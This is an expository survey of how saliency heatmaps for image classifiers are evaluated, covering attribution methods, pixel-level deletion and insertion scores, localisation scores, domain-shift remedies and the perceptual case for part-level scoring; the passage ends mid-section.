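# Part-level and pixel-level evaluation of saliency explanations for image classifiers

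## Heatmap explanations and what it means to evaluate them

A saliency explanation is a heatmap, usually laid over the image, that shows how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. Engineers and researchers use these heatmaps because they cannot interpret a neural network's millions of parameters directly, as they can the few coefficients of a linear regression. The many methods for producing heatmaps give different results for the same image, so users need a way to tell a good heatmap from a bad one. In their tutorial *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) found no widely accepted protocol for evaluating heatmaps.

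Take a photograph of a goldfinch on a thistle. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. From these the classifier computes one raw score for every class it has learned, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

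$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

It matters whether an evaluation tracks the logit or the probability, because the same drop in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. If a classifier has only three classes, with logits of 6 for goldfinch, 4 for canary and 1 for bee, the probability of goldfinch is 0.88. If covering the beak lowers the goldfinch logit by one, the probability falls to 0.72. Had that logit started at 12, the same drop would have lowered the probability only from 0.9996 to 0.9990. For this reason, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, recommended computing contributions to the logit when a prediction is highly confident.

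An attribution map, or heatmap, assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the score of one class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual display, with red for inputs that raise the score and blue for inputs that lower it. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of two birds for which a network gave "bird" a score of 100% and "person" 39%. In their map for "person", most of the evidence comes from the bird on the left.

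### How six methods produce a heatmap

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes very slightly, and adds up the results across the three colour channels. Each product is a first-order estimate of how the logit would change if the value went to zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 can never be highlighted, so if 0 encodes black, the method cannot highlight the goldfinch's black cap.

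Integrated Gradients deals with outputs that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference. Their method therefore collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, normally all black, to the photograph $x$:

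$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting values add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline.

SmoothGrad is a method for reducing noise in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people, so they add random noise to many copies of the image, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps. In their trials, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

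Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer, where the photograph has become a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. For the VGG network, the result has 14 by 14 cells, each covering a block of 16 by 16 pixels when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

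RISE does not need access to the network's internals. It uses random masks to dim parts of the photograph, records the class score each time, and gives each pixel the average score over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. Each mask starts as a small grid, which RISE enlarges smoothly. According to Gomez and Mouchère, a 7 by 7 grid requires about 8,000 runs of the network per photograph.

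LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model with one weight per superpixel. Altered images closer to the original have more influence on the fit. LIME then gives each pixel the weight of its superpixel. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images.

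So the six maps of the goldfinch do not all have the same spatial resolution. Input×Gradient can give two neighbouring pixels on the beak opposite signs, while Grad-CAM may cover the whole beak with one cell and LIME may merge it with the face.

### Why there is no answer key

Comparing a heatmap with a correct one is difficult because any heatmap reduces a complicated function to one number per pixel, which loses information. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, which a person could not take in.

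Even perfect knowledge of the model does not determine a single correct attribution, as a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. In a goldfinch version of their example, the model outputs the smaller of two quantities, the evidence from the beak (1) and the evidence from the wing (3), with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to the beak, because the beak's value is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value, a rule from economics that averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, gives beak and wing one half each. Both attributions are defensible, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call it somewhat subjective to prefer one over the other.

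Looking at a map also does little to show whether it is accurate. Raw gradient maps of photographs are speckled, and most people would call them poor explanations, but Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckles may accurately show what the network does. Experiments on the model can help, but their results can be ambiguous. If blanking out the pixels that a map ranks highest lowers the score, the map may have found what mattered, or the network may have reacted to an image unlike anything in its training. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the image, faults of the model and faults of the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Most later work has kept the experiments and tried to separate these causes better.

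### Faithful, plausible, useful

An evaluation can test a heatmap for at least three desirable properties. Faithfulness is the degree to which the heatmap reflects what the model used. Plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a person expects, regardless of what the model used. Usefulness is how much it helps someone with a task, such as predicting the model's next answer or finding a fault in the training data.

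These differ in a well-known case of a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay on the watermark, a source tag in the lower left corner.

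About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and the benchmark's organisers and users had overlooked it for years. The heatmap only suggested that the model relied on the tag, so the team tested this by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model could no longer classify it as a horse, while the deep network's decision barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Deep networks can also learn this shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark of a horse picture for a VGG16 network trained on the same benchmark.

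Two heatmaps of the Fisher vector model could differ for the same tagged photograph, with one highlighting the tag but not the horse and the other tracing the horse. The first would be faithful but quite implausible, and the second would be plausible but unfaithful. Viewers who knew horses but not the model would probably prefer the second, so judging heatmaps by their preference would favor the one that doesn't show the model's reliance on the tag.

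For somebody checking the dataset, the faithful map is also the useful one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in an extreme case like this, a single test image can expose the problem. But a map could be right about every pixel and still not be useful, if it scattered the tag's contribution among thousands of other specks where no one would notice it. Usefulness has to be tested on people, and the gains so far look modest. In an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, described by Gomez and Mouchère, participants predicted whether a network would recognise a class in a new picture. Seeing heatmaps improved their predictions significantly, though the effect was small.

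The task also matters, because a fault confined to a fifth of one class may escape a reviewer who looks at a few maps, and looking at thousands is tedious. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, recreated this problem by adding watermarks to a varying share of zebra photographs and training networks to tell zebras from horses. They averaged each heatmap over named regions such as eyes, mane and watermark, then combined the results across the test set. The watermark's influence showed clearly once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one, whereas test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%.

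### Pixels, parts and three separate choices

Pixel-level evaluation scores a heatmap by removing, restoring or comparing single pixels, or small patches chosen without regard to meaning. Part-level evaluation scores it by the importance it gives to whole parts that people recognise and name, such as the goldfinch's beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced a dataset of synthetic birds with removable parts. They claimed that analysing explanations at the part level is closer to human comprehension than evaluating them at the pixel level, on the assumption that people think in concepts rather than in pixels.

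Designing a part-level or pixel-level evaluation involves three separate decisions: what, if anything, to remove from the image, what unit to read the heatmap in, and where the reference answer comes from. The reference answer can be the model's own response or a human annotation. The procedures below combine these choices in different ways.

| Procedure | Removed from the image | Unit in which the heatmap is read | Reference answer |
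|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues | Pixels, most important first | Ranking of pixels | Fall in the model's probability for the class |
| Pointing game, also in Petsiuk and colleagues | Nothing | The single highest point | A box that a person drew around the object |
| Share of attribution inside a box, discussed by Sundararajan and colleagues | Nothing | Sum over the object | A box that a person drew around the object |
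| Single deletion, Hesse and colleagues | One whole part at a time | Sum over each part | Fall in the model's logit for the class |
| Segment table, Hinns and Martens | Nothing | Mean over each named region | None; the analyst judges the ranking |

Of the three, the source of the reference answer most affects which property the score measures. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road. A correct heatmap highlights the road, which lowers its score if the reference is a box around the car. Gomez and Mouchère add that such a score grades the model along with the explanation, since a faithful map of a poor model scores lower because of the model's flaws. In the pointing game, the faithful map of the horse classifier, with its peak on the tag, counts as a miss unless the box includes the corner. Scores of this kind measure plausibility, while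 scores based on changes in the model's output aim to measure faithfulness. Both kinds can work with parts. For example, one can compare the importance of beak and wing with the logit drops after their removal, or with a birdwatcher's opinion of which matters more.

Part-level scores that take their reference answer from the model also depend on people, because somebody has to list the parts. Hinns and Martens used twelve named regions for their zebras, which they chose by asking ChatGPT for characteristic regions and editing its suggestions. For the watermark experiment, they replaced "neck" with "watermark", which they could do because they had planted the watermark themselves. With the original twelve regions, the table would have had no row for the watermark, even if the heatmaps highlighted it strongly.

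## Scoring a heatmap pixel by pixel

Pixel-level evaluation requires only the photograph, the heatmap and the classifier, not a list of parts. Most of the scores test whether removing the highest-ranked pixels makes the classifier's output fall quickly. Names for this procedure include pixel flipping, region perturbation and incremental deletion. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the common steps as replacing the $k$ most relevant features with a placeholder value, recording the output for each $k$, and measuring the area under the resulting curve.

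### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two versions that later papers most often cite. The deletion score for one photograph takes five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of the class.
2. Sort the pixels by their attribution, highest first.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in that order to zero and run the classifier again.
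4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If $y_i$ is the output after removing a fraction $t_i$ of the pixels, with $t_0 = 0$ and $t_n = 1$, the area is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i - t_{i-1})\,\frac{y_{i-1} + y_i}{2}$$

Suppose that the classifier's output for the goldfinch photograph is 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are removed. The four strips under the curve have areas of 0.175, 0.100, 0.050 and 0.019, which add up to a deletion score of 0.344. A lower score is better. A worse heatmap of the same photograph might give outputs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, for a score of 0.519. Both curves start from the intact photograph and end at the same blank image, so the difference comes entirely from the order in which the pixels are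 removed.

The insertion score reverses the procedure. The evaluator starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, until the copy is sharp. A high area is good because the output should rise early. Outputs of 0.05, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 would give an area of 0.606.

The formula above joins the points with straight lines. Petsiuk and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify an integration rule, and some papers average the outputs instead. Averaging would change the two deletion scores to 0.37 and 0.51, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same rule.

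Even then, an area of 0.344 means little without a reference point. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two: a random order of removal, which represents an uninformative heatmap, and an order found by brute-force search, which represents the best achievable score. *EvalAttAI* (2023) uses the first to compare models, rescaling every curve so that random removal equals one.

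### The settings an evaluator has to choose

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the classifier to score one heatmap. Removing 224 at a time takes 224 runs. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes a step size equal to the image's width in pixels as one of the usual choices. Larger steps save time but make the curve too coarse to distinguish similar heatmaps.

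Small steps carry a different risk, because changing a few scattered pixels can shift a network's output sharply even when a person would hardly notice the change, as in adversarial attacks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first and then stalled, and connects this pattern with adversarial examples. Some evaluators reduce this risk by removing a small square, such as 9 by 9 pixels, around each high-ranked pixel.

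**Replacement value.** A network needs a value at every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it. For their insertion score, Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a blurred canvas to a plain one, because an oval region restored on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. For their deletion score, they rejected blur because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

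| Replacement | What fills the gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Black, grey or the dataset's mean colour | Creates sharp edges, and changes nothing where the image already has that colour |
| Random noise | A random value for each pixel | Adds a texture that natural photographs lack |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same area | Leaves coarse information behind |
| Training-set patch | Content from another training photograph | Can add evidence for a different class |
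| Simple inpainting | Values computed from the surrounding pixels | Can restore what was there, if the surroundings predict it |
| Diffusion inpainting | New content from an image generator, fitted to the surroundings | Needs much more computation, and can also paint in another class |

Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may have shown their networks quite different images. Zero is black in a raw image, but most pipelines first subtract the dataset's mean colour, after which zero represents a middling grey.

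The choice of replacement for the removed pixels probably matters more than any other setting that concerns the altered image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed randomly chosen patches and measured the area under the output curve while varying one setting at a time. The typical spread of that area (its interquartile range) was 0.188 across replacements, 0.074 across numbers of patches, 0.055 across models and 0.037 across patch shapes.

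**Order of removal.** An evaluator can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good heatmap keeps the output high for as long as possible. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) combined the two orders by averaging the gap between their curves over $L$ removal steps and over all images:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\big)\right\rangle$$

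If the outputs for the better goldfinch heatmap were 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.05 when the least relevant pixels were removed first, the average gap would be 0.266.

Neither order guarantees that a top score belongs to a sensible explanation. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, used a greedy search for the order of hiding patches that would keep a network's output high for longest. In one photograph, the search hid the bird first, but the network still recognised it from the bird-shaped hole left in the background. In two other photographs, the search hid the main object last, as one would hope. Over 1,000 images, the search's orders scored 88% and 91%, depending on how the images were cut into patches, while no actual explanation method scored above 77%.

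Evaluators normally compute the heatmap once, for the intact photograph, and keep using it even after most of the photograph has been deleted. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) compared this practice with recomputing the heatmap after every step. Ignoring the signs of the attributions improved the deletion results of gradient methods when the heatmap was fixed, but keeping the signs was better for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients when the heatmap was updated. Evaluators who publish a deletion score should therefore state whether they discarded the signs.

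**Logit or probability.** Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability, which also depends on the other classes' logits. In the three-class example from the previous section, if blackening some pixels leaves the goldfinch logit at 6 but raises the canary logit from 4 to 6, the probability of goldfinch drops from 0.88 to 0.50, although the evidence for a goldfinch has not changed. Tracking the logit avoids this problem, but logits have no fixed scale, so Boubekki and colleagues rescaled every logit curve to start at one and end at zero before averaging. Hesse and colleagues add that a change in a model's calibration (how confident its probabilities are) can by itself alter a deletion score, which makes the score unsuitable for comparing heatmaps of different models.

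### When a setting changes the winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how much can depend on these choices. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a small network and three explanation methods: plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They computed each method's deletion area with random noise as the replacement, then repeated this with blur, changing nothing else.

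| Method | Area with noise | Area with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

A lower area is better, so LRP moved from last place to first. The areas exceed one, apparently because the horizontal axis counts steps instead of fractions. Both replacements are common in the literature, and a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to suspect that the other ranks LRP differently.

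The team then searched 18 combinations of step size, replacement and normalisation for settings that favoured a chosen method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, plain gradients ranked first in every setting that the search selected, but last when the team averaged each method's rank over all the combinations. They recommend reporting this average rank, which requires running the evaluation many times.

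Blücher and colleagues found an even neater reversal with Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients on photographs:

| Replacement | Removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set patches | Most relevant | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradients |
| Training-set patches | Least relevant | LRP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | Most relevant | LRP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
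| Diffusion inpainting | Least relevant | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradients |

Changing either setting alone moves Integrated Gradients from one end of the ranking to the other, and changing both moves it back. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to how well the classifier handles altered images in general, which they measure by removing patches at random. Since random removal affects the curves for both orders, they combine the two orders into one score, much as the 2015 paper did. They report that the rankings then agreed across 40 ways of removing content. This is probably the safeguard that requires the least computation, since it only doubles the number of runs.

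Other evidence suggests that the problem is less severe. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, varied the size of the removed region and what replaced it for eight methods on ImageNet. Rank correlations between the configurations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion and from 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion, where 1 means identical order. They concluded that these settings change the scores but have only a limited effect on which heatmap scores better. Correlations of this size still allow methods with close scores to swap places, and good methods tend to have close scores. They did not test diffusion inpainting, the replacement that reversed the order for Blücher and colleagues.

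The choice between insertion and deletion can matter more than any setting within either metric. *EvalAttAI* reports that the methods ranked best by deletion may be the worst by insertion, and vice versa. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that sharp heatmaps do well on deletion because removing a few crucial spots is enough to spoil the prediction, while spread-out heatmaps do well on insertion because restoring a broad area brings back secondary information that helps the classifier. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested a similar idea by blurring the maps from Integrated Gradients. Insertion improved from 0.50 to 0.55 and deletion worsened from 0.059 to 0.134, although blurring a heatmap adds no knowledge about the model. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

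### Pointing and overlap

Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline, without altering the photograph. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box around the object. The final score is the share of hits in each class, averaged over the classes.

Overlap scores use more of the heatmap. The evaluator keeps the pixels above some threshold, then divides the area they share with the outlined object by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). If the goldfinch covers 10,000 pixels, the thresholded heatmap covers 8,000 and they share 6,000, the IoU is 6,000 / 12,000 = 0.5.

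These scores have fewer settings than deletion does, and Wickstrøm and colleagues consider them harder to manipulate for that reason. But which method scores higher can still depend on the required overlap. Boubekki and colleagues fitted boxes to heatmaps for CUBv2, a benchmark of bird photographs, and counted how many reached a given IoU with the box a person had drawn. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, succeeded on 97% of photographs at an IoU of 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.7. LRP succeeded on 95%, 71% and 24% at the same thresholds.

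The outline contains no information about the classifier, so these scores measure plausibility whatever the threshold, as in the case of the horse and its watermark. The mismatch is especially clear for classes that differ in one detail. With a box around a whole goldfinch, a heatmap on the tail scores the same as one on the face, even if the classifier uses only the face to tell goldfinches from similar species. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that the pointing game's correlations with four scores based on the model's output all lay between −0.30 and 0.09, and they advise against using localisation to judge explanations.

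Using mosaics of photographs makes scoring less dependent on object outlines. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on a score that places four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of the target class and two of other classes. The score is the positive attribution on the two target photographs divided by the positive attribution on the whole grid. If a goldfinch heatmap puts 60 units on the goldfinch photographs and 20 on the others, it scores 0.75. Since the reference region is a whole photograph, a heatmap that correctly highlights the thistle under the bird gets full credit. The assumption is that evidence for a class lies only in photographs of that class, which is doubtful when the grid mixes similar-looking classes, such as the two Swiss breeds of mountain dog in one of the paper's examples.

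### Domain shift and its remedies

A classifier's output may fall on an altered image partly because the image is unlike those it was trained on. This effect, called domain shift, can distort both the size of the scores and the comparison between heatmaps. If a heatmap's top pixels are scattered over the whole bird, altering them damages the image everywhere at once, so the heatmap's curve may fall faster than that of one that correctly marks the head.

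*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random order of pixel removal in a comparison of explanation methods. A random order contains no information about which pixels are important, but the classifier's output still declined, partly because of the isolated missing pixels.

How strange an altered image is depends on the model as well as the image. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. When they replaced patches with the mean colour, the standard network soon stopped predicting the correct class. The other, whose training included heavily altered images, remained confident even when most of the photograph was hidden. So an evaluator cannot judge by eye whether a replacement is harmless.

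**Retraining after removal.** In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, for example the top 10%, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for larger fractions. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, such images are no longer unlike its training data.

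Testing ten explanation methods at five levels of removal would require training fifty networks, which takes a lot of computation. Hesse and colleagues also object that the comparison between methods is not quite fair, because each method gets its own network, and that the gaps left by removed pixels can reveal the class. If a heatmap traces the goldfinch exactly, removing its top pixels leaves a goldfinch-shaped hole, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. The network's accuracy then stays high, and the heatmap scores badly because it was accurate. The same problem can arise with masks that follow the outline of a part.

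ROAD, or "remove and debias", makes removed pixels harder to detect without retraining the classifier. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours by solving a system of linear equations, and adds a little noise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which introduced ROAD, criticised earlier strategies for producing conflicting rankings and for sometimes requiring a prohibitive amount of computation. ROAD is still much slower than plain deletion because it has to solve the equations.

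It is less clear whether the extra time ROAD takes leads to a different result. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that, for a given explanation method, ROAD and plain deletion largely agreed about which images had good heatmaps, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.93 depending on the method. They suggest that an evaluator short of time may accept deletion with a blurred replacement. However, the two scores can still disagree about which method is best. In their table, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the eight methods but came seventh under ROAD.

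In their 2024 ImageNet study, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune a trained network to prepare it for images with one patch missing. They divide each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and train the network for 30 more passes through the data, blanking out one random patch in half of the images. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the content, its position cannot reveal the class, and the same network can be used to evaluate every explanation method.

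The evaluation then removes one patch at a time. For photograph $x_n$, let $a_{n,m}$ be the sum of the attributions in patch $m$, and let $d_{n,m}$ be the fall in the logit when that patch alone is missing. The in-domain single-deletion score is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\big)$$

where $r$ is the Spearman rank correlation: 1 if the heatmap puts the patches in exactly the order of their effects, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed.

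The fine-tuned network probably uses much the same features as the original model, which is the one the user wanted to explain, though the evidence does not prove this for any single photograph. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on intact photographs, from 76.1 to 76.9%, while accuracy with the most damaging patch removed rose from 41.9 to 54.0%. The probabilities that the network gave to the correct class before and after fine-tuning differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a network of another design.

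The score was also much steadier than deletion. Replacing the blank patch with noise gave a ranking of methods that correlated at 0.99 with the original, and a blurred patch gave 0.96. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was lower, at 0.89. Grad-CAM and related methods did best without fine-tuning, while a version of Integrated Gradients did best with it. Domain shift may therefore explain some of the Grad-CAM family's apparent advantage on ordinary deletion tests.

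Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours on the team's hardware, and every further model has to be fine-tuned separately. The score also doesn't measure how a heatmap ranks the pixels within a patch. Smaller patches would help in principle, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart. Because only one patch is missing at a time, the score doesn't account for combinations, such as two patches that are each enough to recognise the bird.

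### How far recent scores can be trusted

Papers on newer explanation methods still support their claims with the 2018 deletion and insertion scores. *Less is More* (2025) uses them and argues that explanations should be evaluated with objective faithfulness metrics, not by people. Blücher and colleagues had already complained that papers proposing a new method usually report a single setup, so readers can't tell whether the method would win under another.

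It is also uncertain how well the scores carry over to other kinds of image. Most of these metrics come from work on natural photographs, so Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested ten metrics with five explanation methods on three datasets of aerial and satellite images.

Fresz and colleagues propose a direct reliability check from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater who ranks the explanation methods, and compute Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking. When alpha is near 0, the ranking on a new image is hard to predict, and a difference between two methods' average scores is a poor guide for choosing between them.

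The spread across images matters because the leading methods now score so closely. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares a new method with five others using deletion, insertion and a related curve that plots accuracy against the amount of image information restored. All three measures depend only on the order of the pixels. The new method led the next-best one by an average of 0.44%, but the middle halves of the two methods' scores overlapped substantially. Myana and colleagues therefore call the two comparable on these measures and base their case for the new method on localisation and stability.

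## Why part scores may be closer to what people understand

A birdwatcher explaining why a bird is a goldfinch points to the beak or the black cap, not to a set of pixels. Hesse and colleagues based their 2023 argument for part-level evaluation on this observation, and newer papers use the same idea to justify design choices. *Less is More* recommends dividing images into meaningful regions because this can improve human understanding. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) groups image patches into objects and text blocks, on the grounds that attributions to arbitrary patches are hard to interpret.

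As an argument for scoring heatmaps by parts, the idea needs four premises:

- People perceive and describe objects by their parts.
- Explanations are for people.
- A score in the unit that people use predicts their understanding better than a score in pixels.
- The model's reasons can be stated in parts without distortion.

The support for these claims is uneven. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people see parts, but the user studies relevant to part scores mostly measure something slightly different from what the argument depends on.

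### Do people see objects in parts?

Hesse and colleagues assume that people think in concepts. Their example is a flamingo, which people might recognise by its curved beak and pink wings and would describe in those terms. They did not test this assumption with a user study. They had a human expert classify their synthetic birds, with 97.4% accuracy, but only to check that the task could be solved.

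Perception research offers better support. *Parts of Recognition* (Hoffman and Richards, 1984) explains how the visual system could find parts without knowing what the object is. When two solid shapes join, their surfaces nearly always meet in an inward crease, so cutting a shape at its sharpest inward bends gives plausible parts. On a goldfinch, such bends lie where the beak meets the face and where the tail meets the body. One of the paper's demonstrations uses the drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces. When a viewer switches between the two, inward bends become outward ones, and the viewer sees different parts in the same lines.

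Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise an object from an arrangement of simple volumes such as bricks, cylinders and cones. He thought 36 or fewer kinds of volume would be enough, and two or three in the right arrangement would identify most objects. He tested the theory by erasing parts of the contour in line drawings and asking people to name the objects. They mostly failed, even with plenty of time, when the erasures made the volumes impossible to work out, for instance by removing the places where they join, but mostly succeeded when he erased a similar amount of line elsewhere.

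In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) asked people to list the attributes of categories at different levels, such as animal, bird and robin. People rarely listed parts for the most general categories but listed many for the middle ones, and they largely agreed on what the parts were. Middle-level categories also differ from each other in their parts, while narrower categories, such as two kinds of bird, mostly share their parts and differ in other attributes.

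That last result is a problem for part-level evaluation, because the usual bird benchmarks consist entirely of narrow categories. A goldfinch and a canary both have a beak, wings and a tail, but they differ in colour and proportion. A part score can show that a difference is in the wing, for example, but not what the difference is. The problem hardly arises with Hesse and colleagues' synthetic birds, whose species differ in which version of each part they have.

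People also recognise some things without relying on separate parts. In *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, Tanaka and Farah (1993) had people learn faces and then identify single features. People recognised a nose better in the whole face than on its own. This advantage did not appear for houses, scrambled faces or upside-down faces. Birds may be a borderline case, at least for experts. In *Expertise for Cars and Birds Recruits Brain Areas Involved in Face Recognition*, Gauthier and colleagues (2000) found that pictures of birds activated a face-sensitive region more strongly in bird experts than in car experts, although researchers dispute what this activity means.

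Parts may matter less for recognizing scenes. *When Is Scene Identification Just Texture Recognition?* (Renninger and Malik, 2004) reports an experiment in which people saw photographs of scenes for less than 70 milliseconds. A simple model of texture, with no parts or objects in it, gave similar answers and made similar mistakes. Texture and overall shape can be decisive for objects too. A zebra differs from a horse mainly in its stripes, which run across nearly every part of the body.

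So the premise is well supported for how people describe everyday objects, and probably for how they recognise many of them. It is weaker for faces and scenes, and for closely related species, which are the subject of much of the part-level work.

### Who the explanation is for

People want explanations for different purposes. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers showed mock-ups of explanations to users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app. Twice as many wanted to learn from them to get better at identifying birds themselves. Some wanted to know how to take photographs that would make the birds easier for the app to identify, and participants who knew a lot about AI wanted to send corrections to the developers.

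These uses don't all need the same unit. A learner wants the marks birdwatchers use to tell species apart. A developer may care more about a region that isn't part of the bird. One participant imagined tapping a piece of tree that the app had mistaken for a bird part. Similarly, the watermark found in the horse photographs wasn't part of the horse.

If users prefer explanations in parts, that is a reason to present explanations in parts, but it is a reason to score them in parts only if part scores give the evaluator information about users that other scores don't. The user reads the explanation and the evaluator reads the score, and the two can use different units. An engineer could show users a table of part importances and still check the underlying heatmap with square patches, as in Hesse and colleagues' 2024 ImageNet study.

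### Do part scores predict understanding?

A direct test would score several explanation methods at both the part and pixel level, then check which score better predicts how well people understand the model with each method's help. Researchers usually measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's answers to new images. Existing studies provide pieces of this test.

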